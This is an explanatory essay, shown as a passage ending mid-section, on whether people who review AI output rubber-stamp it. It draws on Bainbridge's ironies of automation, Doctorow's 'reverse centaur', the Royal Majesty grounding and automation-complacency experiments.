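# Reverse centaurs and automation complacency: will people rubber-stamp AI output they cannot evaluate?

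## What it takes to check a machine's work

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for work with serious consequences often require a person to review or approve its output before the output takes effect. This person, called a *human in the loop*, might be an engineer who approves a software change that an AI model wrote, or a radiologist who signs a report that a program drafted. Airlines and nuclear plants had people supervising automatic systems long before AI, and the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses. The safeguard works only if the person looks closely enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

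In a hypothetical case, a claims handler at a home insurer gets through 120 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each. A file may run to 60 pages. An AI system summarizes each file in one paragraph and recommends paying or refusing the claim, and no decision goes out until the handler presses a button to approve it. One afternoon, the system recommends refusing a claim for water damage. According to the summary, the pipe had leaked slowly for months, which the policy does not cover. A plumber's report on page 41 of the file dates the burst to a single night. The handler reads the summary, finds it sensible and approves the refusal without opening the report.

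That approval is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving output without an examination that could have revealed an error. It would still have been rubber-stamping if the pipe really had leaked for months and the refusal had been correct. A handler who reads the plumber's report and misjudges it has made a mistake, but she hasn't rubber-stamped the refusal, because she examined the evidence.

Researchers who study people and automated systems use two narrower terms. *Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less often than some standard requires, so that the person misses its failures or notices them late. We can't call someone's monitoring insufficient until we settle how much the job requires. *Automation bias* means giving a machine's advice more weight than the available evidence warrants. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues,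 2024) quotes an older description of this bias, the use of automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Refusing the water claim was a *commission error*, because the handler acted on a machine's wrong advice. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the insurer's system also flags invoices that look altered, but misses one where somebody has changed a 1 to a 7. The handler sees no flag and pays the invoice.

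### Four requirements

To catch the error in the water claim, the handler would have needed time and attention for the file, the competence to recognise the error, evidence other than the machine's own account, and the authority and motive to say no. If any one of these is missing, the review becomes a formality.

Time is the most obvious of these. Even a diligent reader can't get through 60 pages in four minutes. Programmers face a similar shortage of time when they review a colleague's *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared body of code. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads", and that only 16% of its own had received substantive comments before it introduced an automated reviewer. That figure may overstate the problem, because many changes are small and need no comment, and Anthropic was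 announcing a product to address it. Attention can also fail when there is plenty of time. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

The value of time spent checking depends on the reviewer's competence. A claims handler who does not know how the policy distinguishes a burst pipe from a slow leak can read the plumber's report twice and see nothing wrong. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer can be ignorant of a good deal, as long as she knows enough to recognize that a risk is present and which action would avert it.

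A checker also needs evidence beyond the machine's own account. If the handler's screen shows only the summary, she can check only whether it is consistent with itself and with the recommendation, so a fluent false summary will pass. Software has the same problem when a reviewer sees an AI agent's report that its change works but not the output of a test that anyone can rerun. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own.) *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes engineers on one Anthropic team giving the company's model, Claude, something it can run, such as a set of tests, and asking it to show the output. This is better evidence than the model's report alone, although if the model also wrote the test, the output is still partly the machine's own account.

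An overseer can have a stop button and still lack authority. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a button that does not work or an intervention that nobody in the workplace acts on. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These reports of feelings do not show that people without a real choice detect fewer errors. Even overseers with authority may lack a motive to use it. The insurer's handler may be free to override the system, but if approval takes one click and an override takes a written justification, she has a reason not to look for errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats this partly as a problem of job design, because overseers who find the work meaningful are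 more likely to want to do it well, though no interface will change someone whose interests conflict with careful checking.

Sterz and colleagues reach a similar list through philosophy. Their four conditions are causal power (the person can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it through, including keeping her attention on the task) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). They argue that the first three are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and conclude that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A handler who lacks the power to change the outcome, or the means of knowing about it, can therefore neither prevent the harm nor fairly answer for it, whatever job description her employer gives her. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer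 and colleagues (2026) regard this as the most serious way for oversight to fail, because it creates an illusion of control while leaving the person responsible without the means to act.

This analysis of what checking requires leaves open how often people meet the requirements. In the research Sterz and colleagues reviewed, operators caught machines' errors in some settings but let errors through or overrode correct output in others. Overrides alone don't show that someone is checking, because a handler could look independent by refusing a tenth of recommendations at random.

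### Bainbridge's ironies

Supervising a machine that performs well was a recognised problem decades before AI models wrote software. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial plants where computers had taken over the minute-by-minute control of a process. Bainbridge argued that designers see human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. Operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

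Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. When an experienced operator changes a setting, she makes few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots, and the process swings back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has since only watched a computer make the adjustments may be a novice again. This loss of ability after a machine takes over a task is called *deskilling*. It is a problem because operators take over only when something has already gone wrong, and abnormal conditions demand more skill than ordinary ones.

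An operator who must step in within seconds will also have no time to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this. Bainbridge also worried that, while the people supervising automated plants in 1983 had learned the work by hand, their successors would not have.

Bainbridge thought watching a machine was harder than it sounds, partly because vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

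Bainbridge saw "a more serious irony" in installing a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asking the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She called this "an impossible task". The computer takes more variables into account, faster and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for judging whether they are acceptable either.

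Her remedies include using automatic alarms instead of human monitoring, and having operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible. The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training one.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on engineering practice and earlier studies, and it concerns control in real time. The argument applies less strongly to an insurer's office or a software company, for two reasons. A person who reviews a contract or a program can often pause to think, and Bainbridge herself considered people impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Judging an answer can also be much easier than producing it. Someone who could never have found the fault in a program can still run the repaired version and see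 whether it crashes. But the reviewer's task becomes impossible again when a queue of work sets the pace, or when testing an answer requires expertise the reviewer doesn't have.

### What there is to check at the end of 2026

AI systems now give their reviewers far more to check than a paragraph and a recommendation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long the tasks that a model completes half of the time would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put this at up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and researchers often run several sessions at once. AI also writes most of the code at leading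 laboratories. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI generated 75% of new code at Google in April, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

This adds to the checking partly because there are so many items. Changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September, and Wang considers line-by-line human review close to impossible at that rate. Each item is also larger. The reviewer receives a day's work in one piece without having watched it take shape, so she is in the position of Bainbridge's operator, but without the half-hour in the control room. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, nobody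 on its Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

Failures are still too common to ignore. On tasks at the 27-hour mark, a model by definition fails half the time, and somebody has to identify the failures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models). Models do worst where no automatic test exists. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

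A heavier reviewing load does not always lead to rubber-stamping. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms through 300 million recorded work events. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This suggests that reviewers were not, on average, approving everything automatically. Programmers produced more, but review became a bottleneck that kept some of the gains from reaching the firm's output.

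Anthropic's Claude Code team moved most of its code review to machines, aiming for most changes to need at most one person. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. That is a good result for a policy of less human review, though the reversal rate includes only faults that somebody noticed.

### Three explanations

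There are three competing explanations for why people whose job is to check a machine's work might stop checking it. According to the *workplace explanation*, the employer is responsible, because it may set a pace and quota that make real examination impossible. The writer Cory Doctorow calls a worker in that position a "reverse centaur", a person who has to assist a machine at the machine's pace. According to the *attention explanation*, the cause is in the human mind, because people who watch a reliable machine look at it less and less, even when they have the time and mean well. According to the *cost-benefit explanation*, people who check less may not be failing at all, because checking takes effort and it can be reasonable to do less of it where errors are rare or do little harm.

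The three explanations predict different results if the insurer gives the handler twenty minutes per claim instead of four. If the workplace explanation is right, she will open the plumber's report. If the attention explanation is right, she will open such reports for the first few weeks, then less often as the summaries keep turning out to be accurate. If the cost-benefit explanation is right, the extra time will make checking easier, but whether she uses it to check will depend on how often the system is wrong and who bears the consequences of a wrong refusal.

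## The workplace explanation: Doctorow's reverse centaur

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction author and digital rights activist, is the best-known advocate of the workplace explanation. A *centaur*, named after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body, is a person who directs a machine that assists them. Doctorow's reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine that directs them. The insurer's claims handler is a reverse centaur, because a new claim arrives every four minutes and her part is to press the approval button.

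### From chess to checking

This use of "centaur" comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, promoted "advanced chess", in which players may consult a computer during the game. By December 2001, people on an internet chess forum were calling it "centaur chess", according to O'Toole (2026) in the American Dialect Society mailing list discussion *centaur / reverse centaur*. At an online tournament in 2005, a person and a computer playing together beat a computer playing alone, according to ncase's *How To Become A Centaur*.

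Doctorow says that "centaur" and "reverse centaur" come from "automation theory", which his book explains as "the academic study of automation", according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI*. The evidence suggests that they come from chess. In *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* (2021), Doctorow credited "automation theorists" with the idea of the centaur, but his example was chess grandmasters who play with software. In a later passage, which appears in Observational Epidemiology's *The term of the day is "Reverse Centaur"* (2023), he credited "AI circles" and again used chess as the example. The earliest "reverse centaur" in the mailing list's discussion comes from a research paper of September 2021, which presents it as the reversal of a chess term. Doctorow had used the phrase seven months earlier, so he may well have coined it. His argument does draw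 on automation research, since his account of why checking is hard repeats Bainbridge's point about people who monitor machines that seldom fail.

In a 2021 post, Doctorow drew on a *Financial Times* article by Sarah O'Connor about warehouses where robots bring the goods to workers, who pick out the items. Workers pick about 100 items an hour when they walk around and more than 300 in the automated system. They are not checking anything. The robots carry loads well, and the harm comes from the pace they set. "The problem here isn't automation, it's power," Doctorow wrote, and his remedy was a union.

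In two essays of April 2024, Doctorow applied the idea to people who check a machine's work. In a September 2025 column for the science fiction magazine *Locus*, he considered why some people love AI tools and others hate them. His answer, summarised on his blog in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), was that it depends on whether they or their bosses decide how to use the tools. In December 2025 he gave a lecture at the University of Washington based on the manuscript of his next book, according to an announcement in Pam's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025). The book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, came out in June 2026.

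### The argument

Doctorow starts with how AI companies sell their products. In a passage of the lecture that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted on his blog, Doctorow says the companies promise investors that an AI will do a worker's job, and that the employer will fire the worker, keep half of the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. Some AI companies also tell employers to "STOP HIRING HUMANS" on billboards and bus stops in San Francisco, according to Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026). These advertisements are better evidence of how some companies sell AI than of why most employers buy it.

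An employer who buys AI to save on wages needs to keep checkers few and have each one review a lot of output. Doctorow (2024), in *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed*, pointed out that replacing a programmer saves nothing if the company has to hire two more to take turns reading the AI's code closely. He gives the example of Cruise, a robotaxi firm that did pay for supervision. He says it employed 1.5 skilled monitors per car, while an ordinary taxi needs one low-paid driver.

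The checkers also have to find errors that are hard to see. Doctorow argues that this is partly because people are bad at staying alert for something rare and unpredictable, which is what a reviewer has to do when the code is usually fine. He also argues that AI mistakes are particularly deceptive, because a language model continues a text in the statistically most likely way, so its errors take the form that looks most normal. For instance, AI models repeatedly wrote code that called on a software library named "huggingface-cli". No such library existed, but the real one would have had that name if its developers had followed the usual naming conventions. A security researcher then published a harmless library under the invented name, and numerous companies built it into their software without noticing.

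A checker cannot do her job if she has too little time and the errors are too hard to see. Her employer keeps her on anyway, and Doctorow concludes that the employer wants someone to hold responsible. In his lecture, he says the radiologist is there "to take the blame for the AI's mistakes" (quoted in Miessler, 2025, *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*).

### A reading list, an X-ray and a delivery van

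Doctorow's most detailed case is a summer guide that the publisher Hearst produced in 2025 as a newspaper supplement. Its list of recommended books included several that a chatbot had invented, and readers mocked the freelancer whose name was on the list. Jason Koebler of 404 Media, a technology news site, noticed that the same man had written nearly all of the 64-page insert. Koebler had worked on similar lists as an intern at the *Washington Monthly*, where three interns shared the work under an experienced journalist, backed by a fact-checking department. Doctorow infers that nobody could have filled the insert alone without AI, and that the freelancer's real job was to be the human in the loop on a schedule that left too little time to do it well.

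The case is good evidence about workload but poor evidence that AI errors are hard to spot, because anyone can check whether a book exists by looking it up in a library catalogue. The freelancer missed errors he could have found by spending a minute on each title. He may not have had time, as Doctorow supposes, or he may have trusted the chatbot, or decided that nobody would mind. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know his deadline, his pay, and whether he checked more carefully when he had fewer pages to fill.

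Doctorow contrasts this with his own use of AI. He wanted to quote something he had heard on a podcast but couldn't remember which one. He ran Whisper, a free transcription model from OpenAI, on the last 30 hours of audio he had listened to, searched the transcripts for the passage, and checked the wording against the recording. He writes that he was a centaur because he decided how to use the tool. But he also had only one quotation to check, no quota to meet, and access to the original recording. We can't tell from the comparison with the Hearst freelancer which of these differences made him check.

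Doctorow uses the example of a radiologist to show two ways of working with the same AI. In the centaur version, the radiologist reads the X-ray herself, then the AI gives a second opinion. If they disagree, she looks again. In *Humans are not perfectly vigilant*, Doctorow (2024) expected this to produce "better radiology, at a higher price", since the hospital pays for both the software and the extra hours. According to the lecture, AI companies instead offer hospitals a deal in which the hospital fires nine-tenths of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year, and pays half of that to the AI company.

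Suppose, for illustration, that ten radiologists each read 50 X-rays in an eight-hour day, spending a little under ten minutes on each. If the hospital dismisses nine of them, the one who remains has 500 to sign and less than a minute for each. If she still takes ten minutes for each, the hospital needs her colleagues back and loses the saving. Better radiology does not always require more labour, however. In a large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, radiologists found more cancers with less reading work.

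Doctorow's third worker is an Amazon delivery driver. AI cameras in the van track the driver's eyes and deduct points for looking in the wrong direction. The example shows how closely a machine can control someone's work, but it can't help explain rubber-stamping, because the driver, like the warehouse pickers, doesn't approve anything. Doctorow's term covers both people whose movements a machine directs and people who have to vouch for a machine's output, so evidence about the pickers' injuries is little help in predicting whether a radiologist will notice a tumour.

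### Who takes the blame

Doctorow borrows two terms from other writers to describe the checker's position. *Accountability sink* comes from Dan Davies, a former banking regulator and the author of *The Unaccountability Machine*. In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies defined it as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". A sink works only if it keeps the complaints of the people affected from changing how the system operates, according to a passage of the book quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*. The same essay describes a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve a balance sheet. A guest arrives before her room is ready, and the clerk can offer her a voucher but can't pass her complaint up to the executive.

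Davies set out to write a book about how terrible this was, but changed his mind after about a year. A judge who follows the written law also hands part of a decision over to a policy, and we want judges to do that. Davies came to think that a modern economy could not run if individuals made every decision and answered for it personally. He looked for a way to distinguish necessary sinks from those that only let people avoid responsibility.

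Doctorow calls the Hearst freelancer the AI's accountability sink, which changes the meaning of Davies's term. In Davies's cases nobody seems to have made the decision, whereas the freelancer's name was printed on the page. In both uses, though, someone higher up made a decision and is not identified. Readers of the supplement could see who was responsible for the list, but not who had decided that one freelancer should fill 64 pages. Similarly, a refused claimant can find out which handler approved the refusal, but not who set the quota of 120 claims a day. The freelancer did not take all the blame, however, because 404 Media's follow-up story, which Doctorow cites, named Hearst as the guide's publisher.

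The other term, *moral crumple zone*, fits the freelancer better. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects a system by absorbing the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

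Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error, and public blame settled on the operators. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room's designers had not given them the information they needed, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

Elish writes that an operator can end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally". Doctorow goes further. According to a passage quoted in Blodgett's *The Reverse Centaur* (2026), he believes that companies create and fund AI tools for the express purpose of making reverse centaurs. He infers this purpose from how the work is arranged, but the same arrangement could come about without it. A manager who sets a quota of 120 claims because that is how many arrive each day may never have thought about blame,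 but the handler will still have to answer for the refusals. The quota helps predict whether the handler will check, regardless of the manager's motive. The motive matters more for the remedy, because a manager who never meant to make checking impossible may allow more time when someone explains the problem, while one who wanted a scapegoat will not.

The checker can also do more than either term suggests. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds to Elish's account that the person in the crumple zone quietly corrects many errors before they do harm, and that the AI gets the credit for being reliable. Someone who corrects these errors is not rubber-stamping, though she may be overworked and at risk of unfair blame.

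### What a better AI changes

Doctorow's book calls a language model a "word-guessing app", according to a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety* (2026). He has also said repeatedly that AI can't do your job. Neither claim fits the systems of late 2026, which can often finish a skilled person's day of work and write most of the code at leading laboratories. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on whether its answers are right, for example by running the programs it writes. A checker can therefore learn very little from the term "word-guessing" about how often the output will be wrong.

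His argument is stronger for some other jobs. Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026), a mostly favourable review, agrees that language models cannot do what their sellers promise, and cites call centres as an example of businesses that believed they were buying expert automation. The reviewer adds that some companies have already rehired people they had fired.

Most of the argument about checking doesn't depend on these claims. An employer has at least as much reason to cut wages with a good AI as with a bad one, and checkers become less attentive as the machine becomes more reliable. Doctorow made this second point himself in August 2023, in a passage that Willison quoted. He said that if the machine is nearly always right, reviewing its decisions inevitably becomes "just press the green button". This is in tension with the claim that AI can't do the job, because a checker would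 stay alert if the machine were often wrong.

Developers now train models to do more than produce likely text, so the claim that AI errors are hard to spot needs a different basis. Automated testing provides one. If a software company tests an AI's code automatically and has the AI fix whatever fails, the errors left for the reviewer are those the tests missed. Some of those will still be easy to find for someone who looks in the right place. The invented library name looked right on the page, but a programmer who searched for the real library's documentation would have found a different name.

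A better AI changes who suffers from rubber-stamping. If the AI makes more mistakes than the people it replaced, patients and customers get worse service when its output is approved unchecked. If it makes fewer, the service may improve even without real checking. The checker is no better off, because she still has no time to examine the output and still has to answer for the failures. Doctorow's complaint on the worker's behalf therefore still holds if AI improves, but his warning to everyone else depends on error rates, which vary by job.

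### When saving money leaves time to check

However good the AI is, the argument that employers must rush the checker to save wages holds only if checking an item properly takes about as long as producing it. That is roughly true of X-rays, where the work is reading the image. But if a report takes an hour to write and twelve minutes to check thoroughly, one careful checker can keep up with what five writers used to produce, and the employer still saves most of the wages.

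Doctorow describes a case like this in *AI's "human in the loop" isn't*. The Internet Archive, a digital library, is scanning a large collection of journals on microfiche, and an AI identifies the first page, last page and index pages of each one. An operator who used to scroll through many pages now only confirms that the AI has picked the right ones. Doctorow approves of this arrangement, although the operator spends the day checking a machine's output. Code review is harder to classify. Doctorow thinks reviewing code is more difficult than writing it, but a reviewer who can run the program has an easier task than one who can only read it.

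Employers also have choices that Doctorow tends to leave out. They can keep their staff and produce more. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, code reviews took longer after AI agents arrived, the opposite of what he would predict. But when reviews delay the extra output, managers have a reason to rush the reviews. Employers can also stop having people check most of the work, as Anthropic's Claude Code team did.

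Miessler, who writes about technology, expects many employers to stop using people entirely. He loves the idea of the reverse centaur and accepts the point about blame, but he sees the role as a stage on the way to full automation. He expects delivery workers, who used to drive their vans, to sit in vans that mostly drive themselves, then in vans that need them only a little, until the company needs no person at all. He thinks Doctorow gives workers harmful advice by telling them that AI is a bubble whose collapse will expose it as incompetent, when most of the jobs will disappear permanently. If Miessler is right, rushed checkers will be common for a while and then become rare, except where a law or a customer requires a human signature. In those jobs an employer could keep a checker only for her signature, which is very close to what Doctorow describes.

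Giving people more time may also fail to make them check. In the essay that mentions the microfiche project, Doctorow summarises a 2022 paper by Ben Green on human oversight of algorithms in government. Green found that people, including experts, defer to automated systems even when the output conflicts with what they know, and that training and explicit instructions do not fix this. Showing reviewers the steps of an algorithm's reasoning made them more deferential. Doctorow uses these findings to argue against governments that offer human oversight as a safeguard, and they do support his argument. They are equally strong evidence against the idea that pace is the whole cause, because an overseer who defers after training may also defer after twenty minutes with the file.

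The Effective Altruism Forum's reviewer accepts Doctorow's account of how companies use AI today but rejects the conclusion he draws from it, that talk of catastrophic risk from AI is at best a distraction and at worst marketing. The reviewer replies that unreliable products and self-interested salesmen are not evidence of how capable later systems will be. The reviewer also argues that people who worry about those systems should take reverse centaurs seriously, because a society whose institutions have let their human checkers lose skill and influence will be less able to cope as AI improves. Doctorow's book refers to evidence about lost skill from a Polish study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies.

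Since the book appeared, Doctorow has put less weight on what AI can do. On a podcast in the last week of June, published as *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), he argued that the investment bubble and the new work arrangements companies are building on it matter most, whatever the technology can or can't do. This is close to his 2021 position that the problem was power. It is also easier to defend, because a claim about who sets the pace of work does not become outdated when a new model comes out. *Errors, Not Hallucinations* (Pennisi, 2026) quotes the book's advice to switch "from fighting technologies to fighting bosses". For the claims handler, that would mean bargaining for fewer claims a day rather than for a better summary.

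### A programmer who chose the tool

Doctorow distinguished centaurs from reverse centaurs by pace in 2024 and by choice in 2025, and the two criteria can classify the same person differently. In 2024 he wrote that AI turns the programmers it is supposed to assist into reverse centaurs, because it produces code at superhuman speed and they have to review it with perfect attention. He made this argument without considering who had chosen the tool. In 2025 he wrote that someone who chooses to cycle to work may ride badly, but has a fundamentally different experience from a delivery rider with an impossible quota. He likewise saw nothing worth arguing about in a programmer having a chatbot write some stylesheets.

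Suppose a programmer starts using a coding agent in January because she likes it. She finishes three times as many changes as before and works late to read every one. In March her manager makes that number the target for the whole team. The software is the same, and she can still close it whenever she wants, but then she will miss the target. She is still a centaur by the standard of 2025, because she chose the tool, but the target has made her a reverse centaur by the standard of 2024.

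Pace is the better guide to whether she will check. She needs to be free to slow down, or to reject a change and start again, without being punished, and picking the software herself does not give her that freedom. Doctorow says he does not know whether anyone told the Hearst freelancer to use AI, so the freelancer may have been in the same position. If he could not have produced the 64 pages without AI, an order to use it would have made little difference.

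The standard of pace doesn't cover a programmer who has no target. In *Guarding against reverse centaurs* (myndrws, 2026), a developer who uses AI coding tools wonders about becoming a reverse centaur, and about helping to create that role for others. A self-employed programmer with a free afternoon can stop reading an agent's changes because the last two hundred were fine. She has no boss to resist, but she is just as tempted to press the green button that Doctorow described in 2023.

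## The attention explanation: pilots and the monitoring experiments

Aviation safety specialists have worried since the 1970s about people who stop checking a reliable system, as a programmer does when she stops reading an agent's changes because the last two hundred were fine. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about incidents in flight. Some described crews who had stopped watching an instrument or an autopilot that had always worked. NASA's researchers called this *complacency*, which they defined as a self-satisfied state in which a person stops being vigilant because she assumes, without good grounds, that the system is in order.

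Complacency was hard to test as an explanation for accidents, because an investigator who knows that a crew missed a warning can always say that complacency made them miss it. In 1981 Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, asked whether the term was any use to air safety. He argued that dictionary definitions would not settle the question and that researchers needed experiments to find out what causes the behaviour. Nobody published an experiment that showed the effect until 1993.

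### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest at what works out to about half a mile an hour. Late the next evening, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

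When the receiver switched over, it chirped for one second and then displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high. The watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them. The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, and the installer had not connected the receiver's external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark, so the map on the main console continued to show the ship on its track.

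Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position by hand on a paper chart, as the master required. But they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the console and both were wrong. Bainbridge had warned that people can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are, and these officers took their numbers from the same small screen that displayed the warning letters. The ship also carried an independent radio navigation receiver, the Loran-C, and the NTSB found no sign that it malfunctioned. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers twice on the last afternoon and found their positions about a mile apart, although the ship was probably more than ten miles off its track by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

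The officers also relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the cable came loose, both figures came from the same compass and speed readings, so they could not differ. A depth alarm might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting, which effectively switched it off.

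The NTSB wrote that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he saw no need to, because the GPS and the map agreed. The second officer, who took over at eight, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

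An impossible workload can't explain this. The sea was calm and the weather clear, the second officer had slept for seven hours and taken a nap, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. He could have found Nantucket by changing the range on his radar. The NTSB suggested that the officers thought they no longer needed a second source because GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. It named their "overreliance" on automation as a probable cause, alongside the cruise line's poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the signs he had. We can't tell from one accident how much each of these contributed, and we don't hear about voyages on which officers with the same habits noticed the fault in time.

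### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, each person did three tasks at once: steering a drifting marker back to its target, switching pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watching the engine gauges for malfunctions. An automatic system found and corrected most malfunctions, but the person had to catch the ones it missed.

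The researchers varied the system's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed constant, with the system catching either 14 of every 16 malfunctions or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability detected 33% of the malfunctions the system missed, while those with varying reliability detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. The varying system's average reliability fell between the two constant levels, so it can't explain the difference. People apparently kept monitoring a system whose performance they had seen change.

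Parasuraman and colleagues then ran an experiment in which watching the gauges was the only task. People now detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This is evidence against the simplest version of the attention explanation, which is that people stop paying attention to any machine that usually works.

It also helps to explain why an earlier study, in which people had only a radar screen to attend to, looked for complacency and did not find it. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task*, had people watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Some had a computer aid that pointed out aircraft in danger of colliding, but it failed once early in the session and once late. They detected the conflicts it missed as reliably as people working without an aid, although they were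 somewhat slower the first time.

In the 1993 experiment, even the better constant system missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, far more than anyone would accept in an aircraft. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman published a study in which the automation failed only once in half an hour. People doing all three tasks were less likely to notice this failure than to notice an engine malfunction when they watched the gauges without automation. They were also more likely to catch it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who watched only the engine gauges did equally well early and late, but another group, who had only a very simple visual task, got worse with time. Boredom therefore matters when there is almost nothing to look at, as in the older vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, but competing work seems to matter more when the display is complicated.

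The insurer's claims handler officially has one task, but the next claim in the queue competes for her attention much as the fuel tanks did in the simulator. The experiment therefore suggests that a quota would make her less attentive as well as more hurried. It is weaker evidence that she would stop reading the files if she had plenty of time and no queue. We also can't learn from it how often she should read them. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later made this gap the centre of their criticism of complacency research.

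### Believing the warning

The people in Parasuraman's simulator missed failures that the automation had not pointed out. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick also studied people who received wrong advice while the evidence against it was on the screen. In an experiment published in 1999, they gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges, and half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told all of them that the gauges were completely reliable and that the aid was not.

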